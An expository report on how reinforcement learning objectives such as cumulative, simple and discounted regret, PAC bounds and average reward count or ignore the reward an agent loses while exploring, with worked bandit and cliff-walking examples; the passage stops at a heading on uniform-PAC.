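# How reinforcement learning objectives count the cost of exploration

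## What does an agent lose while it learns?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward, and the agent uses what it has observed so far to pick the next action. An agent that starts without a description of its environment can only find out which actions earn high rewards by trying them, and while it tries the poor ones it earns less than it could have. The exploration cost is the part of this shortfall that comes from choosing a worse action in order to learn.

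### The agent and its environment

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it reached that state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated running robot called the Half-Cheetah as its example. The angles of its six joints describe its position, and the task is to run as far as possible within a time limit.

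A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over a stated period. If the task has no end, that sum can grow without limit, so researchers usually apply a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. The value of a policy in a given state is the average return it earns from there. In a finite MDP, at least one policy has the highest value from every state, and this best policy is the benchmark for what follows.

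An MDP with a single state is a bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines, each with its own average payout, and does not know which is best. In each round the agent pulls one arm and sees a noisy reward from that arm only. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) traces the first bandit problems to medical trials. The arms are treatments and each round is a patient, so a wrong pull does great harm if the disease is severe.

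### Why a worse-looking action can be the right one

Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on the data so far, and exploration means taking a different action to learn more about it. An agent that only exploits can keep choosing an inferior action forever.

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The first gives 1 half of the time, and the second gives 1 60% of the time. A greedy agent tries each arm once and from then on always pulls the one with the higher average. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the first arm gives 1 on its trial and the second gives 0. The second arm's average then stays at 0 because the agent never pulls it again. The first arm's average may fall, but it always stays above 0. So in at least one run out of five, the agent settles on the worse arm forever and loses 0.1 per round in expectation, or about 100 over 1,000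 rounds. A few more pulls of the second arm would probably have exposed the mistake.

If the second arm were actually worse by the same margin, each extra pull would lose 0.1 of reward and confirm what the agent already believed. After two pulls the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, so it has to accept some loss in one to avoid a much larger loss in the other.

The problem gets harder with more than one state. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* points out that rewards may arrive late, so the agent's first estimates of an action's value can mislead it. The agent must also reach a state before it can try actions there, and Chen and colleagues note that it does not know at first which states it can reach or how to reach them. A single experiment may therefore take a series of low-reward actions.

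### The gap and the loss curve

To measure the loss, start with a single round. In a bandit, let μ(a) be the mean reward of arm a and μ⋆ the mean reward of the best arm. The gap of arm a is

Δ(a) = μ⋆ − μ(a),

and the gap in round t, written Δₜ, is the gap of whichever arm the agent pulled in that round. The definition uses mean rewards because a poor arm will sometimes pay well by luck. With means, as Chen and colleagues remark, the loss can never be negative.

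In an MDP, the gap compares values instead of single rewards, because an action also affects the rewards the agent can get later. Many tasks come in episodes, which are separate attempts of a fixed length. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define an episode's gap as the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent followed. For tasks that never restart, *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) uses the difference between the best value and the agent's own value at the state it occupies at time t. Because the agent's earlier actions led to that state and the best value is also measured from there, the gap at time t leaves out any damage the agent did before t.

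Plotted round by round, the gaps Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃ and so on form a loss curve. Suppose three arms have means 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and an agent pulls them in turn, ten times each, before it commits to the arm with the best average. For the first 30 rounds, the curve cycles through 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the total loss over those rounds is 10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5. The curve then stays at 0 if the agent chose the best arm, or at 0.1 or 0.4 if noisy rewards made another arm look better. For any bandit algorithm, the total loss is the gap of each arm times the number of times the agent pulled it, added up over the arms. To keep this total low, the agent must rarely pull arms with large gaps, even though it doesn't know the gaps.

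The agent cannot calculate its own loss curve because it has only estimates of the arms' true means. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021) describes regret, the sum of the gaps, as a quantity external to the agent, whose beliefs about the arms are uncertain. Someone who knows the true means, such as the person who wrote a simulation, can draw the curve.

The curve is also random, because chance affects which arms the agent pulls. Theorists either average over runs or prove a bound that holds with high probability.

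No learner can keep its curve at zero in every environment. Suppose two environments each have one good arm and one bad arm, but in swapped positions. Before its first pull, the agent can't tell which environment it is in, so whichever arm it pulls first is the wrong one in one of them. If it tosses a coin to choose, it is wrong half of the time in both. No learner should therefore be expected to match the benchmark, an agent that knew the best policy from the start.

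### From a curve to a single number

To compare learners, we have to turn each one's loss curve into a number. Dann and colleagues observe that the common performance measures are all functions of the same sequence of gaps. An objective can therefore be seen as a choice about which parts of the loss curve count, and how much.

The plainest choice is to add everything up. Cumulative regret after n rounds, usually just "regret", is

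Rₙ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ.

An agent that always pulled the best arm would expect to earn n × μ⋆. This amount does not depend on what the learner does, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising total expected reward, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. It also gives the usual standard of success, that regret should grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The average regret per round then shrinks towards zero, even if the total keeps growing.

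Simple regret looks at one decision only. After n rounds of trying things out, the agent recommends an arm J, and its simple regret is the gap of that arm:

rₙ = μ⋆ − μ(J).

Simple regret does not count poor pulls along the way, as *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) notes when contrasting it with cumulative regret. The agent need not recommend the arm it pulled last, so it can sample bad arms up to the final round and still recommend the best one. This is why Bubeck and colleagues warn that the simple regrets of successive rounds do not in general add up to the cumulative regret.

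The third formula keeps every round but gives the early ones more weight. Discounted regret is

Δ₁ + γΔ₂ + γ²Δ₃ + …,

averaged over the agent's possible runs. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, use it to express time preference. At γ = 1 it is ordinary regret, and the smaller γ is, the more the near-term gaps matter relative to the distant ones.

The discount in discounted regret determines how much a loss matters according to when it occurs during learning, whereas an MDP's discount factor, which is part of the definition of return, determines what a policy is worth from a given state onwards. An objective can discount returns without discounting regret. For example, *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* defines regret by computing each gap from discounted values and then adding the gaps with equal weight,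 so a loss in round 5,000 counts as much as a loss in round 5.

### Two learners with the same regret

A small example shows how much the choice of formula matters. A bandit has twelve arms with noiseless rewards. Ten arms give a reward of 0, one gives 0.99 and one gives 1. Two learners know that no arm can give more than 1. Learner A has bad luck and tries the ten zero-reward arms first. In round 11 it finds the arm that gives 1 and stays there. Learner B starts on the arm that gives 0.99, treats that as good enough and never tries another.

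After 1,000 rounds, A has lost 1 in each of ten rounds and nothing since, while B has lost 0.01 in every round. Their loss curves have very different shapes, but the area under each, which is the total loss, is 10.

| Way of counting, over 1,000 rounds | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative regret | 10 | 10 |
| Loss in the final round | 0 | 0.01 |
| Number of rounds with a loss above 0.05 | 10 | 0 |
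| Discounted regret, γ = 0.99 | about 9.6 | about 1.0 |
| Costliest stretch of 10 rounds | 10 | 0.1 |

A and B have the same cumulative regret. A has the lower final loss, which is also the simple regret if each learner recommends the arm it is using. B does better in all the remaining rows, which count the mistakes above a tolerance, give more weight to the early rounds or measure the worst window.

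The agents tie only because the comparison stops at 1,000 rounds. After 500 rounds, A has lost 10 and B has lost 5; after 2,000, A has still lost 10, while B has lost 20. A's early loss lets it avoid the 0.01 that B loses each round, so A needs 1,000 rounds to break even with B. Whether that early loss was sensible depends on how long the agents will be in use.

Discounting moves the break-even point later. Over 1,000 rounds, B has the smaller discounted loss at any factor between 0 and 1, because more of its losses come late. The factor affects only the size of the gap. At 0.999, A loses about 10.0 and B about 6.3, a much narrower gap than at 0.99.

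None of these numbers is the single correct one. If the rounds were patients, A would have given ten people a useless treatment and everyone after them the best available, while B would have given every patient a very slightly worse treatment than the best. People can reasonably disagree about which is better, but the choice of formula determines which counts as better before any learning starts.

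### What regret already counts

Standard regret includes the reward an agent loses by exploring. Each of A's ten wasted pulls adds its full loss of 1 to the sum, even though A was learning. Chen and colleagues describe regret as covering both the reward lost on exploratory actions and the reward lost when an agent with too little data acts on bad estimates. The greedy agent lost about 100 in the second way, by never going back to the better arm. The sum does not show how much of the loss came from each source.

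Regret, one of the field's most widely used measures, counts the losses from exploration, so the general complaint that reinforcement learning ignores them is wrong about regret. The complaint has more force against objectives that depend only on the end of the loss curve, which raises the question of who uses those objectives and why. For regret, the question is what a plain sum misses when it treats A and B as equal.

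## Why do the usual objectives leave that loss out?

Many reinforcement learning objectives depend only on the end of the loss curve, or on a limit that no finite part of the curve can change. Each one drops the loss at a different point in the mathematics.

### Where the loss drops out

The most common objective is the expected return of a policy π,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

averaged over the possible starting states and over chance. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the objective of reinforcement learning in general. The formula describes an agent that uses π from its first step to its last. A learner keeps changing its policy, and J(π) has no term for the policies it used before it arrived at π. If two algorithms end up with the same driving policy, they get the same score, even if one of them crashed ten thousand simulated cars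 on the way and the other crashed ten. Discounting doesn't bring the crashes back, because time in the formula starts at the moment the finished policy takes over.

Another objective is convergence, meaning that the agent should eventually get everything right. The best-known example is Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, note that these estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 whatever policy the agent follows, provided that it keeps updating every state-action pair and its step sizes meet standard conditions. An agent that acts at random forever can therefore learn the optimal values even though the rewards it collects never improve.

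A stricter condition, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", also covers behaviour. The agent must try everything infinitely often, and its actions must become greedy in the limit. As *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise, meets the condition in small problems if ε shrinks to zero. In large or continuous problems, the agent can't visit everything infinitely often, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem puts little restriction on how fast ε shrinks. In a bandit, setting ε = 1/t in round t gives about 14 random pulls in the first million rounds, while ε = 1/√t gives about 2,000. Both schedules meet the condition, but which one earns more depends on how hard the arms are to tell apart, and the convergence result doesn't cover that.

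*Exploration Potential* (2016) uses the same kind of target, asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to learn to act optimally in the limit in every environment of a given class. The paper proposes a measure of how uncertain the agent still is about the value of the optimal policies, and shows that the agent reaches the target if and only if this measure goes to zero. Because the target concerns only the limit, a million bad steps at the start don't affect whether the agent reaches it.

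A third family of objectives, like simple regret, scores only what the agent recommends after its trials. The agent should recommend a policy close to the best or, in best-arm identification, the single best arm. A trial that loses 1 counts the same as a trial that loses 0.01.

Long-run average reward looks like an exception because it uses the rewards the agent really collects. Let g⋆ be the best achievable average per step, and suppose the agent loses L in total while it learns and nothing after that. Its average over h steps is

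(h·g⋆ − L)/h = g⋆ − L/h → g⋆ as h → ∞,

however large L is. Learner A, which wasted ten rounds on worthless arms before it found the best one, has the same long-run average as an agent that knew the best arm from the start. Learner B, which settled for 0.99, stays 0.01 below. So this objective does register a loss that never stops, including one that follows from a mistake the agent can't undo. It has no room for a loss that ends.

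### Why these objectives suit the way people train agents

In a simulator, a robot that falls over uses up a little computing time. Researchers can train it overnight, keep only the final policy and deploy it. If the falls do no harm, an objective that leaves them out is a fair description of what the researcher wants.

Episodes reduce the loss from mistakes further, because the reset to a starting state after each episode limits the loss from any one mistake to the rest of that episode. According to Sharma and colleagues, typical training runs contain thousands or millions of trials, with a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. On a physical robot, someone has to carry out each reset. A robot learning to close a door needs a person to open it again after each success, and the episodic formula has no term for that person's time.

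To find out how much resets contribute, Sharma and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on two simulated animals and varied the time between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Performance fell sharply as resets became rare. For a running cheetah, this happened because each value estimate builds on the next one, and very long chains of estimates made learning unstable. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps fixed the problem. The same fix did not work for a fish that had to swim to a target. Without a reset, a fish that has reached the target must swim away before it can practise again, so frequent resets had been providing part of its exploration.

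Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019), in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, describe how an agent that falls badly and is not reset keeps losing reward and also stops learning, since it gathers little useful experience lying on the ground. In ordinary episodic training, the agent suffers only the penalty, because the next episode restores its ability to learn. They therefore compared methods by average reward over the agent's whole lifetime. In one task, a hopping robot had to match a target speed that changed without warning. Two standard policy-learning algorithms averaged −2.42 and −13.1 per step, while Lu and colleagues' method, which plans ahead with a model when its value estimates look unreliable, averaged about 0.5. The standard algorithms fell even though all of the methods had access to an accurate model of the current physics.

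Benchmarks reinforce the habit. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) point out that most of the common benchmarks are episodic, and that researchers usually cut naturally endless tasks, such as simulated running, into episodes for training. For the field's celebrated results, from Atari games to the Go program AlphaGo, researchers likewise trained an agent, extracted a policy or value function, and tested it.

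Even research on agents that never stop learning can keep the usual objective. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that meets a sequence of tasks, and defines the agent's objective as a policy's expected return averaged over all the tasks seen so far. This measures whether the agent has forgotten earlier tasks, but leaves out the reward it lost while learning each one. The paper also proves a regret bound, but defines regret as the accumulated prediction error of the agent's world model, compared with the best fixed model. Low regret in a paper's abstract therefore may not mean that the agent lost little reward while learning.

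### Two evaluations of the same learner

Sharma and colleagues separate two things an algorithm produces at each time t: the action aₜ it takes in the world, and πₜ, its current best guess at a good policy. The two can differ, and each has its own evaluation.

Deployed policy evaluation scores the guesses:

D = Σₜ [J(π⋆) − J(πₜ)],

where π⋆ is the best policy and lower is better. The J values come from separate test runs that the agent doesn't learn from. D looks like regret, and it does reward fast learning, because a good guess at step 1,000 counts for more steps than a good guess at step 100,000. But it is a sum of simple regrets. The actions aₜ appear nowhere in it, so an agent could break something at every step and still have a D close to zero.

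Continuing policy evaluation scores the actions:

C = lim (1/h) E[r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_h, a_h)] as h → ∞,

where higher is better and πₜ plays no part. As a limit of average reward, C has the weakness shown above, and any finite loss vanishes from it. In their experiments Sharma and colleagues had to stop somewhere, so they reported the average over the actual training run. That number does include the early losses, and in this respect it is a better measure than the definition it stands in for.

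The benchmark has six simulated robot tasks, with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. "Naive RL" simply runs a standard algorithm. FBRL learns a second policy that undoes the task so that the robot can try again. R3L alternates between attempting the task and running a controller that seeks out unfamiliar states, and VaPRL generates a curriculum of practice problems. The table gives the results for two tasks, moving a mug to a marked spot and closing a door, each with a maximum score of 1.

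| Method | Mug: final policy | Mug: average during training | Door: final policy | Door: average during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RL | 0.32 | 0.012 | 0.00 | 0.373 |
| FBRL | 0.94 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.329 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.369 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.009 | 0.94 | 0.574 |

On the mug task, naive RL has the worst final policy of the four methods but the best average reward during training. Its lead in average reward over VaPRL is within the margin of error over five runs, but its lead over R3L is not. Sharma and colleagues explain that naive RL gives the robot an incentive to reach the goal and stay there collecting reward, whereas the other methods make it leave the goal to practise. On the door task, the final policy of naive RL never closes the door from its starting position, while that of FBRL always does. Yet the robot earned more reward during training with naive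 RL than with FBRL.

The two rankings sometimes agree. VaPRL did well on the door task by both measures, and R3L came first by both on two harder tasks, so an agent can make up the reward it loses to practice before training ends. Rewards on the mug task were also very low. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step with the mug in place, so the best method's average of 0.012 means the mug was in place about 1% of the time.

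### The case against judging the finished policy

Bowling and Elelimy object to judging an agent by its artifacts, their term for a policy, a value function or any other frozen record of what the agent has learned. They argue that artifacts are the wrong goal for continual learning. If an environment has a fixed optimal policy, an agent that finds it has no further reason to learn. The environments that do call for continual learning are too large or too changeable for any policy the agent can represent to stay best. No one can restart the real world, either, to measure a policy's expected return repeatedly from the same starting point. In such a setting there is no separate test phase, because the agent trains on all its past experience and is tested on all its future experience, so an evaluation should look at how the agent behaves.

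Their proposal is hindsight rationality, a concept from game theory. At each time t the agent has a history hₜ of everything it has done and observed, and a learning rule σ that picks its current policy from that history. A deviation φ is a systematic change to those picks, for example "whatever policy the rule picks, use policy π instead". Let Gₜ be the discounted reward from time t over the next H steps. The agent's regret for not having deviated is

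ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ] − E[Gₜ | σ, hₜ] ), for t = 1 to T.

Each term measures how much better the deviation would have done from the situation the agent was in. Discounting restarts at every t, so late situations count as much as early ones. An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if ρ(φ) goes to zero for every φ in the set. This definition does not assume that the environment is an MDP.

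Bowling and Elelimy answer three objections. One is that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. They reply that researchers can estimate this by reweighting the actions in the agent's own data, as they already do for bandits, provided that the agent chooses randomly enough to sometimes take the deviation's actions. These random actions reduce the agent's reward. Another objection is that an agent that had deviated all along would have ended up in different situations. They accept this and measure from the situations that did occur, much as some existing methods evaluate one policy on states that another policy visited.

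They concede the third objection. Two agents in the same environment reach different situations, so comparing their values of ρ does not show which agent did better. Leaderboards may still have to use expected return.

Because of that concession, hindsight rationality can leave out the cost of exploration. Suppose an agent's first action drops it into a pit where every action earns 0 forever. From the second step on, no deviation would earn more, so every later term is zero, and the one bad term, divided by T, vanishes as T grows. The agent is therefore hindsight rational. A finite exploration loss disappears the same way, as it does from average reward. Hindsight rationality makes behaviour central to evaluation again and can show whether an agent keeps adapting to the situation it has reached, but we need another measure for what the agent lost on the way there.

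### Cliff walking

A small example shows that the choice of objective can change which behaviour an agent learns. In the *Q-learning* section of their textbook, Sutton and Barto place an agent on a grid with the start in one bottom corner and the goal in the other. The cells between them are a cliff. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that a step off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent explores with ε-greedy, with ε fixed at 0.1.

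They compare two algorithms with nearly identical update rules. After taking action A in state S, receiving reward R and arriving in S′, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(S, A) towards

R + γ · maxₐ Q(S′, a),

and SARSA moves it towards

R + γ · Q(S′, A′),

where A′ is the action the agent takes next. The maximum in Q-learning stands for a future in which the agent never explores again. In SARSA, A′ is sometimes a random action, so the estimates include the effect of random actions. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* makes the same point, that SARSA's values depend on the exploration policy in use.

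Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge of the cliff, while SARSA learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. During training, Q-learning gets less reward than SARSA because its random steps sometimes take it over the edge.

In the usual layout, the short route takes 13 steps, ten of them from cells directly above the cliff. A tenth of the agent's moves are random and a quarter of those point down, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling from each of the ten cells. It gets past all ten without falling about 78% of the time, which works out to about 0.29 falls per episode, or a loss of 29 points. The detour along the top row takes 17 steps and so loses 4 more points in steps than the short route. By this rough calculation, the short route scores about 25 points per episode worse than the detour while the agent explores at this rate, and 4 points better once the random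 steps stop.

Whether Q-learning was the right choice depends on how long the agent will run without exploring. After 500 training episodes at these rates, it is about 12,500 points behind SARSA and needs some 3,100 episodes without random steps to catch up. If only the final policy counts, the comparison leaves out those 12,500 points. Sutton and Barto add that both algorithms would end up on the optimal route if ε shrank gradually to zero, so SARSA takes its detour because the random steps continue.

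### Putting the noise into the objective

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, turn SARSA's behaviour into an explicit objective. With probability α, the agent has to follow an exploration policy π₀, such as uniformly random actions. Otherwise it follows its own policy π. The α-optimal policy is the π that gives this mixture the highest expected return. In the cliff example, an α-optimal agent keeps its distance from the edge because an exploratory action could take it over.

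To find that policy, Shani and colleagues move the noise from the agent into the environment. They define a surrogate MDP in which choosing action a earns

(1 − α) · r(s, a) + α · (the average reward under π₀ in s),

and they mix the transition probabilities in the same proportions. The best policy in the surrogate MDP is the α-optimal policy in the original, so existing algorithms can find it with small changes. In one version, the agent's memory simply records the action it chose in place of the random action it ended up taking.

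This approach introduces a bias. Let L be the most an agent can lose by taking a single exploratory action in any state, if it acts optimally afterwards. Even with perfect estimates, the noisy agent can fall short of the true optimum by up to αL/(1 − γ), which equals L when α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. However, the result is less sensitive to errors in the agent's value estimates, because a share α of its actions doesn't depend on them. Shani and colleagues also prove that once the α-optimal policy is known, reducing the noise never makes that policy perform worse. They show that this guarantee fails in some environments for the Gaussian noise common in robot control.

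*Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* reports training and test scores separately. On five Atari games chosen because one wrong move can end the episode, the version with the altered memory clearly beat the standard algorithm on some games in both phases. On River Raid it scored 11,476 against 8,602 in training and 12,846 against 9,049 in the test. On Breakout it was slightly behind in the test. In the simulated robot task Hopper it scored much higher in training (2,566 against 1,864) but no higher in the test (3,037 against 3,099). The choice of games favours the method, but the River Raid result is relevant even to someone who cares only about the final policy. One reason Shani and colleagues give for taking the noise into account is that an agent that keeps falling off cliffs also collects poor data.

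A modified cliff maze shows how the bias can lead to a bad policy. The goal lay beyond a narrow passage, and finding the passage took a lot of exploration, so α was set to 0.3. With that much noise, the α-optimal policy was to stay on the near side and never try to reach the goal. The remedy was to tell the agent in advance to explore less around the passage, which requires knowing where the danger is.

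This objective is still the return of a fixed policy, only a noisy one. It takes α as given, and it leaves out whatever the agent loses because its estimates are wrong. The same limit applies to a result by Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, who calculate what they call the cost of exploration exactly. Their agent acts in continuous time, discounts at rate ρ, and receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of its action distribution, a measure of how spread out its choices are. The bonus pays the agent to keep exploring. They define the cost as

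(best return with a fully known model) − (return of the exploring agent, without its bonus).

They solve the case in which the state responds linearly to actions and the reward is quadratic. There the best distribution is a normal one, centred on the action that an agent with full knowledge would take, with a variance proportional to λ. The cost is

λ/(2ρ).

The cost has a simple form because a more sharply peaked reward increases the loss from a given deviation but reduces the variance of the action distribution by the same factor. The expected loss is therefore always λ/2 per unit of time, and discounting it at rate ρ over an infinite horizon gives a total of λ/(2ρ). With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05 the cost is 1, and halving ρ doubles it. The cost doesn't depend on the environment, so the designer can calculate it before the agent starts.

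λ/(2ρ) can be independent of the environment only because the calculation assumes an agent that already knows the environment. Wang and colleagues' exploring agent centres its actions on the right one and loses reward only because it spreads them around that centre. In this report's terms, λ/(2ρ) is the cost of a policy of permanent randomisation. A real learner also loses reward while it centres its actions in the wrong place, and that loss does depend on the environment.

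### When ignoring the loss is right

Leaving out the loss is correct when the reward lost during exploration doesn't matter to anyone. Training in a simulator comes close to this case if the policy stops learning before it is deployed. Computing time still matters, but the number of trials measures it better than the reward lost in them. For the same reason, it can make sense in meta-reinforcement learning to give an agent a few exploration episodes whose rewards don't count.

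Leaving the loss out is also a reasonable approximation when the loss is real but small next to what the policy will earn later. The cliff walker's loss of 12,500 points hardly matters over a million episodes of use. This argument depends on an estimate of how long the policy will stay in use, and it fails if the environment changes before the policy has earned enough to make up for the loss.

Sharma and colleagues recommend judging a robot by its deployed policy if the task takes many trials to learn and nobody will be around to reset the robot once it is in service. Judging it this way encourages the robot to set up its own practice. If the robot can learn from a few trials, or if resets are easy where it works, as they might be in a waste-sorting plant, they say it can learn on the job and its designers can judge it by the reward it collects there.

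Practice that involves poor performance can also be useful in itself. When Sharma and colleagues started the trained mug-moving policies from unfamiliar positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while those from FBRL and VaPRL lost 14.3% and 2%. These two methods had spent their training getting into awkward positions and out of them again. In a simulator, poor performance during that practice affects no one. When a cleaning robot learns in an occupied home, the residents have to live with a dirty floor in the meantime, and a score for the final policy doesn't include that.

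## What does regret count, and what does it hide?

An algorithm with low regret can't have lost much reward to exploration, but regret can't fall below a certain limit. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out the minimum regret a bandit algorithm must have in the long run if it is to do well whatever the arms' means are.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

An agent that always pulls the first arm has zero regret whenever that arm is the best, so the bound covers only consistent algorithms. An algorithm is consistent if, in every bandit of a given class, its expected number of pulls of each worse arm grows more slowly than T^a for every a > 0, where T is the number of rounds.

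The bound also uses a measure of how easily data can tell two arms apart, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For arms that give 1 with probability p or q, and otherwise 0 (Bernoulli arms), it is

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the true probability is p, then n pulls typically produce data that are about e^(n·d(p, q)) times as likely under p as under q. Lai and Robbins proved that a consistent algorithm must, on average, pull each worse arm a at least about

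ln T / d(μ(a), μ⋆)

times once T is large.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose two arms have means 0.85 and 0.80. The agent has to rule out another bandit with the same first arm but a second arm whose mean is just above 0.85. Only pulls of the second arm help it tell the two bandits apart. If the agent gives up on the second arm after n pulls, it would make the same decision in the other bandit with probability about e^(−n·d). It would then pull the wrong arm in nearly all T rounds, so the average number of wrong pulls there is about T·e^(−n·d). For this number to grow more slowly than every power of T, n must be at least about ln T / d.

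In this example, d(0.80, 0.85) is about 0.0090, so the agent needs about 111 ln T pulls of the worse arm. Each pull loses 0.05, which gives a leading regret term of about 5.5 ln T. Over a million rounds, that is about 1,530 pulls and a loss of 76, and a second million rounds adds less than 4. The formula describes growth at large T and can mislead at small T. At 1,000 rounds it gives a loss of 38, but an agent that chose an arm by coin toss in every round would lose only 25 on average.

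Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call an algorithm optimized if it attains the bound exactly. Their two main examples are Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one under current beliefs, and KL-UCB. In round t, KL-UCB gives each arm an index, which is the highest mean q that satisfies

n · d(p̂, q) ≤ ln t (roughly),

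where n is the number of pulls of that arm so far and p̂ its average reward. The agent then pulls the arm with the highest index. An arm can have a high index because it has paid well or because the agent has hardly tried it.

A similar bound holds for an MDP that never restarts. After T steps, any consistent algorithm has a regret of at least about K(M) ln T, where the constant K(M) measures how hard the MDP M is to learn. K(M) is determined by the least regret needed to gather enough evidence against every rival MDP that matches M wherever M's best policies keep visiting but has different best policies. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, gives an algorithm that attains this bound in every finite MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other. The algorithm uses a regularised version of K(M), because K(M) can jump when M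 changes only slightly, so the agent can't just calculate it from its estimates.

### Worst-case rates

The logarithmic bound holds for one fixed bandit as T grows, and its constant depends on the gap. If the gap halves, d falls to about a quarter, so the agent needs four times as many pulls and loses about twice as much in total. But an agent can never lose more than the gap times T, so very small gaps cause little loss. For a given T, the hardest bandits have gaps of roughly 1/√T. With a million rounds, that gap is 0.001, and the agent can barely tell the arms apart before the rounds run out. If it picks the wrong arm throughout, it loses 1,000.

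If the means can be anything between 0 and 1, every algorithm for k arms has a worst-case regret of at least the order of √(kT), and the best algorithms match this up to a constant factor. For an episodic MDP with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the rate over T episodes is

√(S·A·H³·T),

up to logarithmic factors, if the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. In a small MDP with 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps per episode, this comes to about 390,000 over ten million episodes, or 0.04 per episode out of a possible return of 10. The constants and logarithms left out of the formula can make the real guarantee much weaker.

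Chen and colleagues write that researchers have only recently settled the worst-case limits for finite MDPs, in several but not all of the standard models.

### Counting bad episodes instead of adding up losses

The sample complexity of exploration is another way to score a learner. It counts the episodes in which the agent's policy falls short of the best by more than a tolerance ε:

N(ε) = the number of episodes k with Δₖ > ε.

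An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) stays below a fixed bound however long the agent runs. The bound must be polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) instead uses the term for an algorithm that outputs a policy within ε of the best after a set number of episodes. Like simple regret, this second definition doesn't count losses during learning.

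Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where N(ε) with a suitable ε counts severe complications but not mild side effects. But N(ε) counts a loss just above ε the same as the worst possible loss, and neither N(ε) nor regret depends on whether the bad episodes occur close together or spread out.

An algorithm can satisfy either guarantee and fail the other. Learner B, which earns 0.99 instead of 1, has an N(0.05) of 0, but its regret is 0.01·T, which grows without limit. Many PAC algorithms behave this way because they are designed to stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best.

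The opposite case is an agent that follows the best policy except in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it follows the worst one. After a million episodes it has made only 20 mistakes, and its regret grows like log T. But it never stops making the largest possible mistake, so N(ε) is infinite for any ε below that size. A hospital that used this algorithm indefinitely would give the worst treatment to infinitely many patients, despite the excellent regret bound.

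Both agents are artificial, but Dann and colleagues prove that the conflict is real. No algorithm can have sublinear expected regret in every two-armed Bernoulli bandit and also a finite PAC bound for small ε. Their proof compares two bandits. In the first, the arms have means ½ + α/2 and ½, so the second arm is worse. In the second bandit, that arm has a mean of ½ + α and is the better one. Suppose that in the first bandit the agent pulls the second arm at most N times, ever, with probability β. The few rewards it saw from that arm could also have come from the second bandit, so there it abandons the better arm with a probability of at least

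β · (1 − 2α)^N,

and from then on it loses α/2 per round forever. However small this probability is, the expected regret grows in proportion to T. With α = 0.1, N = 50 and β = 0.9, the probability is about 0.000013, and the expected loss is less than 1 over a million rounds. The conflict is therefore a fact about infinite time, and it may take a very long run to show up.

A PAC guarantee limits regret somewhat over a fixed number of episodes. Suppose the agent may lose up to 1 per episode in its first 1/ε² episodes and up to ε per episode after that. Its total loss over T episodes is then at most about 1/ε² + εT. If the designer knows T and sets ε near T^(−1/3), this bound is on the order of T^(2/3). For a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

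### Uniform-PAC

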